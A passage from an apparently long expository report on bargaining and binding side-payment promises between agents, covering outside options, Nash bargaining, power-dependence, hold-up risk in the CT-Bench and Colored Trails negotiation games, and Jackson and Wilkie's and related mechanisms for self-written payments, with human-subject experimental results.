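The two solutions disagree because they make different assumptions about how P-Red gets its 70 points when there is no deal. The outside-option principle comes from a model in which the players take turns making offers and each round of delay shrinks everything they could get, say, by 10%. Without outside options, the proposer only needs to give the other player what it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. If x is the proposer's share, then 1 − x = 0.9x, so x is about 0.526. Out of 140 points, the first proposer gets 73.7 and the other player gets 66.3. If the rounds follow each other faster, each delay shrinks the total less and the split gets closer to 70 each.

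If P-Red can leave and collect 70 whenever it has just refused an offer, P-Blue has to offer it 70 when proposing and can keep the other 70. When P-Red proposes, P-Blue will accept 63, because waiting a round for 70 is worth only 0.9 × 70 to it. P-Red therefore gets 77 if it goes first, and this advantage also disappears as the rounds get faster. The option to leave guarantees P-Red at least 70 but doesn't let it demand a share of the remaining surplus. In this model, P-Red earns nothing while the players negotiate and has to end the talks to collect its 70.

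The result changes if something outside the players' control may end the talks. A breakdown would leave P-Red with 70 and P-Blue with 0, so P-Blue has much more to fear from holding out. If this risk is the main reason to agree, the 70 belongs in Nash's formula and P-Red should get 105. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also cover the cases in between. Write λ for the rate at which talks break down, ρ for the rate at which a player discounts the future, and b for what that player gets after a breakdown. In the limit of very fast offers, the disagreement payoff to use in Nash's formula is

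q = λb / (λ + ρ).

If both players are equally impatient and λ equals ρ, P-Red's disagreement payoff is 35. The deal then gives P-Red 87.5 and P-Blue 52.5, with a payment of 22.5.

CT-Bench is closer to the breakdown case. The players have eight turns to agree on a contract, and they lose no chips or points by talking. If they run out of turns, the game starts without a contract and P-Red can cross alone. But the known deadline also favors whoever makes the last offer that can still be accepted. P-Red opens the negotiation, so if each message counts as a turn, P-Red makes that offer in turn seven. Backward induction then gives P-Red the largest payment the rules allow. With nine turns, P-Blue would make that offer, and P-Red would get almost nothing.

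Small changes to when a player may leave also affect the outcome. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a player can leave right after the other refuses its offer, as when traders make quick deals by telephone. A player can then threaten to hang up if its offer is refused, and the other believes the threat in some equilibria but not in others. In the face-to-face version, a player must hear a counteroffer before it can leave, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal with a better offer.

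Experiments with people don't suggest that P-Red would get 105. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found in their experiment that the outside-option principle predicted deals well compared with the conventional use of Nash's formula. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had subjects earn the amounts they would keep if they failed to agree. About a quarter of the time, one person's amount was more than half the total at stake, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Their subjects, like those in many earlier experiments, made less use of a strong position than theory predicts.

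### The cap of 20 points

CT-Bench limits each promised payment to 20 points. Finishing alone earns 20 points, so no payment can push a final score below zero, even for a player with no chips left. P-Blue would finish with 11 chips, so it could promise much more without going below zero.

The cap rules out the Nash solution's payment of 40. The product of the players' gains rises with the payment up to 40, so Nash's rule now gives the largest payment allowed, 20, which leaves P-Red with 85 and P-Blue with 55. A take-it-or-leave-it offer by P-Red leads to the same scores. The cap doesn't change the result under the outside-option principle, where the payment is only 5. The cap therefore protects the dependent player, P-Blue, which keeps at least 55 of the 70 surplus points however hard P-Red bargains.

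The size of the payment also limits how much help P-Blue can buy. The payment must exceed 5k for k tiles, so a payment of 20 can cover at most three. With four tiles, P-Red would only break even, although its help would still add 70 points to the joint reward.

### Power as the other side's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), by the sociologist Richard Emerson, gives a general explanation of why the independent player has more power. Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship, and that calling somebody powerful means little without saying over whom. In his theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when it cares more about goals that A can help or hinder, and less when it can reach those goals some other way.

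P-Blue needs P-Red's help to earn 75 points, while P-Red, before any contract, needs nothing from P-Blue. This difference comes from the layout of the board, since both start with the same number of chips. On a different layout, P-Red could have the same chips and be the one asking for help.

Emerson listed four changes that make such a relationship more equal. The weaker side can care less about the goal or find another source of help. If a third player also had spare red chips, P-Blue could let the two suppliers compete. Each would gain from any payment above 5, so they would undercut each other until the price was close to 5. The weaker side can also leave the stronger one with fewer alternatives, typically by joining others in a coalition, as workers do when they unionise. A coalition would do little here, because P-Red can cross the board without a partner.

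The remaining change is to give the stronger side a larger stake in something the weaker side controls. Emerson called this giving status, and his examples range from prestige to money. A payment contract does the same thing. If P-Blue owes P-Red 20 points when P-Blue reaches the goal, P-Red can still cross alone, but it now depends on P-Blue for those 20 points, so it matters to P-Red whether P-Blue gets across.

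Emerson's definitions don't determine how large the payment should be. He left the exact relationship between stakes, alternatives and dependence to be settled by experiment. His account suggests that every improvement in P-Red's alternatives increases its advantage, which fits the Nash solution better than the outside-option principle.

### Who is exposed when costs come first

The sellers in the experiment by Yao and colleagues faced the hold-up problem because they had to spend money before the price was settled. On the board, either player can face it, depending on which tiles come first.

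Without a points contract, P-Blue could offer a trade in which P-Red pays for one red tile on P-Blue's route and P-Blue pays for two blue tiles on a different six-move route for P-Red. If both keep their word, P-Red scores 75 and P-Blue scores 65, so both gain. But the promises aren't binding, so either player can refuse when it is time to pay.

If the red tile comes first, P-Red pays for it and P-Blue needs nothing more from P-Red. P-Blue then saves 10 points by refusing to pay for the blue tiles. P-Red has lost 5 points, and if it has already left its red route, it may have to turn back at 5 points a move. P-Red could have crossed alone at the start, but relying on P-Blue's promise has made it partly dependent on P-Blue.

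If the blue tiles come first, P-Blue pays for both and P-Red can refuse to pay for the red one. P-Red then scores 80 instead of 75, and P-Blue scores 0. P-Blue is no better or worse off for having gone first, since its chips are worthless unless it finishes. Two self-interested players who foresee this make no exchange, so P-Red scores 70 and P-Blue scores 0. Wyse and colleagues had six language models play copies of themselves in this version of the game without contracts, and none beat both of these scores on any asymmetric board.

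The problem also occurs when both players need help. On some boards both tiles next to the goal are red, so P-Blue needs P-Red's help one move before the end. By then P-Red may already have all the help it needs. It can save 5 points by refusing, while P-Blue loses everything. Wyse and colleagues call this bottleneck control. If P-Blue has bound itself to pay more than 5 points when it reaches the goal, P-Red does better by helping.

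Even with the points contract, P-Red bears its costs first and gets paid only if P-Blue finishes. If P-Blue makes a mistake after the red tile, P-Red is left with 65. If P-Red expects P-Blue to finish only 80% of the time, it would need a payment above 5/0.8, or 6.25. A contract that paid P-Red as soon as it covered the tile would shift this risk to P-Blue.

The players can avoid the problem by trading simultaneously. In a second version of CT-Bench, they swap chips directly, and a swap takes effect as soon as the other player accepts. If P-Blue gives two blue chips for one red chip before either moves, the scores are 75 and 65, and neither player has to trust the other. Leftover chips of any colour are worth 5 points, so they can serve as money. Swapping eight blue chips for one red would produce the Nash solution, with 105 points for P-Red and 35 for P-Blue, and the 20-point cap would not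 prevent this. Such swaps work because chips change hands instantly, whereas an agent that spends an hour on another agent's task can't exchange that hour of work for payment in a single moment.

### How people and programs played the original game

CT-Bench is based on Colored Trails, a game that Grosz, Kraus and colleagues introduced in 2004 in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*. Their version had four players on a 6 × 6 board with five colours. The players negotiated and sent each other chips, then moved. Agreements weren't binding, and the software delivered all chips at the end of the negotiation, so players couldn't wait to see whether the others had kept their word before sending their own. If players care only about their own scores, game theory predicts that they will send no chips.

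Grosz and colleagues compared 208 computer science students, who played 143 games across all conditions, with programs that other students had written. On one board, one player could reach the goal alone, while each of the other three needed a chip that only this player could provide. In the self-sufficient role, 81% of the programs neither sent nor received any chips, compared with 11% of the people. Most people in that role both gave and received chips, and some gave chips away for nothing, which no program did.

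The people did better as a result. On this board, when players couldn't see each other's chips and only their own performance counted, an average of 2.4 out of 4 people reached the goal, compared with 1.1 programs. The people averaged about 142 points and the programs about 70. The students who wrote the programs came from the same population as the students who played, so they apparently designed agents to be less generous than their classmates were in person.

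The researchers also wrote their own programs and tested them in groups of four. Programs that never gave chips away averaged 72 points on this board, because only the self-sufficient player finished. Highly cooperative programs, which offered two chips for one when they needed help and almost always answered requests, all finished and averaged 223. When three of these cooperative programs played with one of the students' programs, their average fell to 169, while the students' programs, which were less generous, averaged 198. The cooperative programs still did far better than a group made up only of students' programs would have. A binding payment would let a program help another player without the risk of ending up with fewer points than that player.

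Grosz and colleagues tested something close to a side payment by adding a share of the other players' performance to each player's score, though this bonus took nothing from the other players' scores. On the board with one self-sufficient player, the bonus was 0.9 times the others' average. The average number of people who reached the goal rose from 2.41 to 2.73 when chips were hidden, but hardly changed when chips were visible (2.60 and 2.61). Across both boards, significantly more people reached the goal with a bonus than without one.

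The bonus made no significant difference to how the students designed their programs. Eleven teams received scoring rules with the bonus and twelve received rules without it. Their design documents showed that they had seldom used the scoring rule to decide which exchanges to make. They mostly had their programs try to reach the goal with as many chips as possible, so a reward for helping others could not affect what the programs did.

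## If every agent can promise payments, do they reach the best outcome?

Whenever help benefits the recipient more than it burdens the helper, some payment would leave both better off. Agents who can make binding promises will promise such a payment when help goes only one way, but they often fail to when each agent can affect the other and use promises to influence what the other does.

### Coase's argument

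The optimistic view goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which considers a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and destroy crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, a third steer costs an extra $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd kept at two, so a cattle-raiser who adds the third steer gives up that $3. Either way, the third steer is worth adding only if it brings in more than $3 after other costs, which is also when it raises the total value of what the two neighbours produce. The law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

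For bargaining to reach the best outcome, Coase required that the law settle who holds which right, since nobody can trade a right without knowing whose it is, and that bargaining be costless. AI agents may bring bargaining closer to costless. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

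Coase also noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to be paid more for shrinking it again. He treated such manoeuvres as preliminary steps that don't change the final outcome. The later objection to his argument starts from these manoeuvres.

### Promises before play

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2005, grant Coase everything he asked for. The players know each other's payoffs, promises cost nothing to make, and a court enforces all of them. The players then interact in two stages:

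1. All players simultaneously announce binding promises. Each promise states how much one player will pay another in each possible outcome of the game.
2. Having seen all the promises, the players choose their actions.

With two players, player 1's final payoff in outcome x is

U₁(x) = v₁(x) + t₂₁(x) − t₁₂(x),

where v₁ is its payoff in the original game, t₂₁ is what player 2 promised it and t₁₂ is what it promised player 2. Promises can't be negative, so no player can tax or fine another. Nobody has to sign anything either. In the contracts described so far, both sides agreed to one set of terms, whereas here each player writes its own promise and the other can't veto it.

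In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two players, Row and Column, can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. Both players enjoy the good, whoever pays for it. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. A lone contributor gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other player gets 4. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
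|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Row holds back | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without promises both players hold back. If Row contributes, Column gains 2 by holding back, and Row loses 3 as a result. Row could therefore sensibly pay Column anything from 2 to 3 for contributing, and Column could do the same for Row. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) builds a solution concept on such payments, which a player receives for not deviating and which never exceed what the payer could lose. Suppose Row and Column each promise to pay the other 2 for contributing.

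| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Row holds back | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, contributing is now at least as good as holding back, so both contributing is an equilibrium. Economists had known since the 1970s that promises could have this effect. But they had allowed only limited kinds of promise, such as matching the other player's contribution, and hadn't asked whether players free to promise anything would choose these.

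They wouldn't. Suppose Column's promise of 2 stays in place, and Row replaces its own with a promise to pay Column 1.1 for each unit either of them contributes.

| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Row holds back | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Column is offering Row 2 to contribute, but Row has promised to pay Column 1.1 if Row contributes, which makes Column's offer too small to work. Row now does better by holding back, whatever Column does. Column can see this and contributes alone, because that leaves it with 0.1 instead of 0. Row's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, while the joint reward falls from 4 to 3.

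Column has the same temptation, so the two promises of 2 are not an equilibrium of the two-stage game. Neither is any other pair of definite promises. In every equilibrium, the players choose their promises at random, and Jackson and Wilkie show that these equilibria are inefficient.

### What a player can secure alone

To find out which outcomes are stable, Jackson and Wilkie ask how well a player could do if it were the only one making promises. They call this its solo payoff. Since a promise may leave the game with several equilibria, they assume that the worst one for the promising player follows:

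uᵢˢ = sup over tᵢ of [ min over NE(tᵢ) of Uᵢ ].

NE(tᵢ) is the set of Nash equilibria once player i's promise tᵢ is in force, including those in which players randomize. "Sup" means the highest value the player can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

In the public-goods game, Row can promise Column 1.1 for contributing. Row then holds back and gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, and Column contributes because it gets 0.1 instead of 0. By lowering the promise towards 1, Row can get as close to 3 as it likes. It can't get more than 3, because the joint reward is 3 when only Column contributes, and Column won't accept less than the 0 it could get by holding back. Having both contribute would be even worse for Row, because Column would need 4, the amount it could get by free-riding. So the solo payoff is 3 for Row and, by symmetry, for Column.

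A player can get its solo payoff even when the other player makes promises, because it can cancel the other player's promises. Suppose Column has promised Row 2 if Row contributes. Row promises Column 2 if Row contributes, which sends the money back, and adds its solo promise of 1.1 if Column contributes. The net payments are the same as if Column had promised nothing, so Row gets its 2.9. Row can cancel any promise Column makes in the same way.

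So no outcome is stable unless each player gets at least its solo payoff. In the public-goods game, those payoffs add up to 6, but the largest joint reward is 4.

Jackson and Wilkie's Theorem 1 shows that an equilibrium of the original two-player game survives the introduction of promises exactly when it gives each player at least its solo payoff. If it gives a player less, that player cancels the other's promises and makes its solo promise. If it gives each player at least its solo payoff, they can promise nothing and play as before. If one of them does make a promise, they play the resulting equilibrium that is worst for that player, which gives it no more than its solo payoff.

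Outcomes that weren't equilibria to begin with need some promises to hold them in place, and these can strengthen the other player's hand. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, the promises that Row must make to support an outcome raise what Column can secure from 6 to 7. Theorem 3 takes this into account. Take an outcome x and the final payoffs u₁ and u₂ that the players are to have in it. Each player's minimal promise is to hand over anything it would get above its target when the other player sticks to x:

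tᵢⱼ = max(vᵢ − uᵢ, 0) if player j plays its part of x, and 0 otherwise.

A player's modified solo payoff is what that player can secure when the other player's minimal promise is in force. By Theorem 3, two players can support x with payoffs u₁ and u₂ if and only if each player's payoff is at least as high as their modified solo payoff. In that case, the minimal promises alone are enough to support x with those payoffs.

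Cooperation is still possible in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, such as Jackson and Wilkie's second example, in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can try to defect and pay the other to keep cooperating. The payment must cover what the other player would gain by defecting as well, which is 1 in the public-goods game, this second game, and the prison version described earlier.

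| | Payoff from defecting alone | Price of the other's cooperation | Solo payoff | Payoff if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second dilemma | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Prison sentences | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the last two games, a player does no better by buying the other's cooperation than by cooperating itself. Mutual cooperation is therefore supportable, with each player promising to pay 1 if it defects on a cooperator. Defection is dominant in all three games, so whether promises work depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as the order in which players rank the outcomes.

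### Promises that destroy a good equilibrium

Promises can improve the outcome even when nobody ends up paying. Consider a game in which two players, Row and Column, get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. Row can eliminate the worse one by promising to pay Column 2 if Row chooses B and Column chooses A. Column then does better with A whatever Row does, so both choose A and Row owes nothing.

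In another of Jackson and Wilkie's games, the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium and promises destroy it.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up and Left give the largest joint reward, 4, and neither player gains by moving away alone. But Row would rather have the 3 it gets at Middle and Centre. It can promise to pay Column 3 if Row plays anything other than Middle, and 0.1 if the outcome is Middle and Centre. The first promise makes Middle the best choice for Row whatever Column does. The second makes Centre the best reply for Column, so Row gets 2.9, and it can get closer to 3 by promising less than 0.1. Column can do the same with Right, so each player can secure almost 3 when it is the only one making promises. These solo payoffs add up to almost 6, but only 4 is available, so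 the equilibrium at Up and Left doesn't survive when both players can make promises, and neither does any other.

The file-format game from earlier has the same problem. Each agent could get 3 by binding itself to its favourite format, but no pair of choices gives the two agents more than 5 in total.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows the same manoeuvre in a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

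| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best outcome for the pair is for Row to swerve and Column to go straight, which gives them 3 in total. Suppose Row promises to pay Column 20 if that happens. Row's payoff there drops from 1 to −19, so Row now prefers to go straight even if they crash, which gives it −10. Column's best response is to swerve. Row then gets 2 instead of 1, Column gets 0 instead of 2, and their total falls to 2. Row never pays the 20, because its seemingly generous promise serves only to commit it to going straight.

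Row's promise commits it to going straight, much as the bet commits the house buyer in Schelling's example, but the promise is easier to undo. Column only has to promise to return the 20, though it must do so without seeing Row's promise, because both announce at the same time. Column can also commit itself to going straight, by promising Row 20 if Column swerves. Each player's solo payoff is therefore 2, and the two again add up to more than the game can provide. If both players make these commitments at once, they both go straight and crash.

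A court might refuse to enforce a promise that depends only on what the promiser does, because the other side gives nothing in return. Jackson and Wilkie reply that a player can get almost the same effect by letting the payment vary slightly with the other player's action.

### Promises between competing firms

Two standard models of competition show how much depends on the details of a game. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and the one with the lowest price gets all the customers. Without promises, two firms with equal costs undercut each other until neither makes a profit. They can sustain the monopoly price if each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit whenever it undercuts. That payment cancels the gain from taking the rival's half of the market.

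In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the price depends on total output. Suppose there are two firms, the price is 60 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Without promises, each firm produces 20 and earns 400. If they restricted total output to the monopoly level of 30, they would earn 900 together. But one firm could bind itself to producing 36 by promising to pay its rival a large sum otherwise. The rival's best response would be to produce 12 and earn 144, so the first firm could pay it 144 to produce nothing. The first firm would then sell 36 units at 24 each and keep 864 − 144 = 720. Both firms can attempt this, but they can't both get 720 because they can earn at most 900 together, so the monopoly output isn't supportable.

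"Efficient" here means best for the two firms only. Customers are better off when the agreement fails, which raises the question of what contracts anyone should enforce. In the village forest, the same kind of failure does harm. Jackson and Wilkie find that shared resources usually fail their test, because a user can pay others to hold back while it keeps using the resource heavily.

### Three or more players

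With three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome when players can promise payments. Players can also support any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game.

This is because a third player makes it expensive to cancel another player's promise. Suppose player 1 wants to bind itself to an action, so it promises to pay 100 if it does anything else. If player 2 is the only other player, it can cancel the promise by offering to return the 100 it would receive, at no net cost. With a third player, player 1 can promise 100 to each of the others. Player 2 would then have to pay player 1 back 200 while receiving only 100. It won't accept that net loss of 100 if 100 is more than anything at stake in the game.

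The third player can be an outsider who takes no action in the game and can only make or receive payments. Adding this outsider lets Row and Column support mutual contribution to the public good, which gives each of them 2. The outsider works like an escrow agent, who holds a deposit and returns it if the depositor behaves as agreed.

Every equilibrium survives, including the one in which nobody contributes, so the players can reach the good outcome but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. The theorem also assumes that players don't team up. A coalition of everyone except player 1 can cancel player 1's promises as easily as a single opponent can in a two-player game, and an escrow agent could join such a coalition. The outcome also depends on who may pay whom. In one example, two players act and two others care about the result. Efficient play is supportable if anyone can promise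 payments to anyone, but not under the restriction in an earlier model by Prat and Rustichini, where only the two who care can pay and only the two who act can receive.

### Timing and private information

Jackson and Wilkie thought it mattered little that players announced their promises simultaneously, because a player who can respond to the other's promises can still cancel them and get its solo payoff. But *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later paper, finds that efficient equilibria are, in a certain sense, more likely to survive when two players take turns making binding offers.

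*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) extends the problem to advice, where one player knows something the other doesn't. Players can also promise to destroy money instead of handing it over. In one example, which can be read as a sale, the seller knows whether a product is sound, and it is sound half the time. The seller earns 4 from any sale. The customer gets 4 from buying a sound product, 2 from walking away from a defective one, and 0 otherwise. Without promises, the customer always buys, and the average payoffs are 4 for the seller and 2 for the customer.

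Now suppose that both make promises at the same time. The seller promises to destroy 5 if it sells a defective product, and the customer promises to destroy 12 if it buys one. The seller then prefers to give honest advice, and the customer buys only sound products. Nobody destroys anything, but the seller now averages 2 and the customer 3, so their joint reward has fallen from 6 to 5. The customer's promise keeps the seller from going back to selling every time. A customer who ignored the advice would now average −4 by always buying and 1 by never buying. To get the customer to always buy, the seller would therefore have to pay it 5 on average, but those sales are worth only 4 to the seller.

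This equilibrium is bad, but the same game also has an efficient one. In another of Geffner's examples, an efficient equilibrium always exists if the uninformed player promises first, but none exists if the informed player goes first or if both promise simultaneously. The failure therefore comes partly from the procedure for making promises, and other procedures can fix it.

### When only one agent needs help

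The result can be much better when only one agent's actions affect the other. Jackson and Wilkie apply their theorem to a steel mill whose output harms a laundry. The laundry promises to make up whatever profit the mill loses by cutting output, and keeps the rest of the gain. The output that is best for the laundry therefore also maximises the joint reward, so Coase's conclusion holds. The mill has nothing to gain from making promises of its own, because nothing the laundry does affects it.

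The dataset example has the same structure. A's solo payoff is 0, since it could only give money away by promising payments. B's is 6, because it can get data worth 10 to it for barely more than A's cost of 4. These payoffs add up to exactly the 6 units of surplus that sending the data creates, so this outcome is supportable, but only if B pays 4 and keeps the whole surplus, which leaves A no better off than if it had kept the data.

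Under the coco value, B would pay 7. B pays only 4 because it writes the offer, and A can only decide whether to send the data. A could try to hold out for more by promising to pay B 100 if A sends the data, so that 4 would be far too little to persuade A to send it. But B can promise to return the 100 along with the 4.

On the CT-Bench board, if P-Red's only decision is whether to pay for the red tile, P-Blue pays 5 and both score 70. Wyse and colleagues instead expected that the player who can finish alone might extract more from the other. In CT-Bench, P-Red can also refuse to sign a contract that pays it only 5.

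The good result depends on the help being strictly one-way, and small additions to the game can prevent it. In CT-Bench, P-Red could refuse to help P-Blue, leaving P-Blue with chips it can't use, and offer it a tiny sum to pay for four blue tiles on P-Red's path to the goal. P-Red would then get almost 90 points instead of 70. If the players could promise payments for any move, their solo payoffs would be about 90 and 70, for a total of about 160, but only 140 points are available.

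It also fails if the dependent agent can hurt the helper. In another game from Geffner and colleagues, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if they both choose A, and both lose 2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2, the helper, gets −3. A payment between 3 and 10 from player 1 to player 2 would leave both better off than if they both chose A. But player 1 can do better by promising to pay a large sum if it chooses A, which binds it to B. Player 2 would then lose 2 by choosing A, so a payment of just over 1 is enough to make it choose B. Player 2 ends up with about −2, whereas it would get 0 if neither player could make promises. It can resist by binding itself to A in the same way. The solo payoffs are therefore 9 and 0, which add up to more than the highest possible total of 7, so no pair of definite promises is stable.

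## Which negotiation rules make self-written payments work?

The failures in the previous section all occur under one procedure, in which both players write whatever promises they like, announce them once and simultaneously, and cannot refuse each other's promises. Other procedures do better, but most make the efficient outcome possible without guaranteeing it, and some leave one side with almost all the gains.

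### Narrower promises

The oldest remedy restricts what people can promise. In the matching schemes that economist Joel Guttman studied in 1978, people announce how much they will add for each dollar someone else gives to a public good, then decide how much to give themselves. Suppose two neighbours each get 60 cents' worth of benefit from every dollar spent on a shared garden. Without matching, neither gives, because each would lose 40 cents on every dollar. If each promises to match the other's gifts dollar for dollar, giving one dollar puts two into the garden and returns $1.20 to the giver, so both give.

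*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) extended the idea to many situations in which one agent's actions help or harm another. In its compensation mechanism, agents set prices for each other's actions. Coase's farmer, for instance, would announce what the cattle-raiser must pay per steer, and the cattle-raiser would announce what the farmer receives per steer. The cattle-raiser pays a penalty if the two figures differ, and then chooses the herd's size.

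The cattle-raiser wants to match the farmer's figure to avoid the penalty. If both figures were higher than the damage done by one more steer, the farmer would profit from a larger herd, so would lower the charge to get one. If both were lower, the farmer would raise the charge. The figures are stable only when they equal the damage, and at that price the cattle-raiser chooses the efficient herd. When the figures differ, the two payments don't balance, so a third party has to cover the shortfall or keep the excess.

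The Prisoner's Dilemma allows a simpler version without a third party. Each player names an amount it will pay the other for cooperating, and then both choose their actions. Take this game:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| Row defects | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Row gains 3 by defecting and Column gains 4 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Suppose Row offers to pay Column 5 to cooperate, and Column offers to pay Row 4 to cooperate.

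| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 8 | 4, 7 |
| Row defects | 4, 5 | 3, 4 |

Each player now gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both cooperate, Row pays 5 and receives 4, and Row ends up with 5 and Column with 8. If Row offered more than 5, it would pay more for the same result. If it offered 4, Column would be indifferent and might defect, which would leave Row with 4 instead of 5.

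The restriction works because it lets a player pay only for the other's cooperation. This rules out the promise Row used to undo Column's offer in the public-goods game, which was to pay Column if Row itself contributed. Without such promises, there can be an equilibrium in which each player offers 2 and both contribute.

The mechanism still leaves some Prisoner's Dilemmas unsolved. If one player must be paid far more than the other to cooperate, the net payment could leave the payer worse off than if both had defected. Varian says agents must also know the size of the benefits and costs they impose on each other, but he adds that naive agents can reach the same result by adjusting their prices step by step. For example, the cattle-raiser could copy the farmer's last figure while the farmer moves the charge in whichever direction raises profit.

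### How people used these offers

James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested the game above on human subjects in 1999. The cooperation rate was 26% without payments and 50.5% with them.

*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005; published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2007) reports a harder test, using three games in which reasonable offers make mutual cooperation an equilibrium but leave mutual defection as another. In one game, mutual cooperation pays 40 to Row and 52 to Column, and mutual defection pays 28 and 24. Suppose Row offers 12 and Column offers 16. When Column cooperates, Row gets 44 by cooperating and 40 by defecting. When Column defects, Row gets 24 by cooperating and 28 by defecting. Column faces the same kind of choice, so each player should cooperate only if it expects the other to.

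The subjects were 144 students, and recruitment favored those with high grades or degrees in mathematics and science. They played 25 rounds for money, with partners drawn at random from a group of four. Six of the nine sessions allowed payments. Payments raised the cooperation rate from 15.8% to 53.9% in the game just described, from 17.5% to 68.1% in a second game, and from 10.8% to 42.9% in a third.

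The exact offers mattered more than the theory predicts. Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when offers made cooperating with a cooperator strictly better for both players than when they left at least one player indifferent. Charness and colleagues compare an offer that only just suffices to an offer of nothing in a bargaining experiment, where a player loses little by rejecting it and punishes a selfish partner. In the game described above, both players cooperated after 77% of adequate pairs of offers when the offers were equal, 52% when they brought the players' final payoffs closer together, and 40% when they drove them further apart. However, only 22 of the 169 adequate pairs were equal. What a player had been offered affected its choice, but what it had offered to pay had no significant effect.

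### The right to refuse

Jackson and Wilkie assume that players accept every payment they are offered. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, lets players refuse payments. Both players simultaneously announce which payments they will make in each outcome and which they will accept.

This right doesn't help on its own. Yamada's example has the same payoffs as the public-goods game, where joint contribution gives the players 4 in total. Suppose Row's share is 2 or less. Row would get 4 by holding back while Column contributes, so Row contributes only if holding back would oblige it to make a payment that Column has agreed to accept. Row can now refuse everything Column offers and promise to pay just 1.5 if it holds back while Column contributes. Row then does better by holding back whatever Column does. Column contributes because that gives it 0.5 instead of 0,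 and Row ends up with 2.5, more than its share from joint contribution.

Self-written payments work when each player's acceptance depends on the offers themselves. Suppose each player promises to pay 2 if it holds back while the other contributes, and accepts the other's payments only if the other has promised exactly the same. If Row promises 1.5 instead, Column rejects the money, and the equilibrium they then play gives Row at most 1 instead of 2. Yamada proves that two players can support any efficient outcome with such rules, provided that each gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises. A version for any number of players also cancels the payments if anyone refuses one. As long as nobody's final payoff is negative, these promises never exceed what the payer earns in the outcome concerned, so players don't need the enormous promises that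 Jackson and Wilkie allow.

The acceptance rule must be binding, because Column commits to it before seeing Row's offer. It is also as brittle as Tennenholtz's programs that compare texts, since it rejects any offer that differs from the agreed one, even a more generous one. A single document that both sides sign gives each the same protection more simply. Letting one agent draft a contract for everybody, which the others can only accept or reject, also restores efficiency. Christoffersen and colleagues use this procedure with reinforcement-learning agents.

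### Taking turns

Players can also write their promises one after the other. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that this has some advantage over simultaneous promises for efficient outcomes that are already equilibria of the original game.

Chicken has such an outcome. If Row swerves and Column goes straight, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2, for the largest available total of 3. When both made promises at once, each could try to bind itself to going straight, and they might crash. Suppose instead that Column writes its promises first and Row second. Row can always get 2 by returning whatever Column has offered and binding itself to going straight. That leaves at most 1 of the 3 units for Column. Column can get that 1 by promising to pay Row 1 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. Swerving then also gives Row 2, and a slightly larger payment would make Row strictly prefer it. If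 Row writes first, Column binds itself to going straight, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 2.

Both orders lead to the efficient outcome, and whoever writes last gets 2. The players may therefore disagree about the order. They also need a way to close the negotiation, because the player who wrote first would like to add another promise.

### A vote to cancel

The game at the end of the previous section is harder, because one player has to help at a loss.

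| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without promises, both players choose A. But player 1 can commit to B and buy the helper's cooperation for just over 1, which leaves the helper with about −2.

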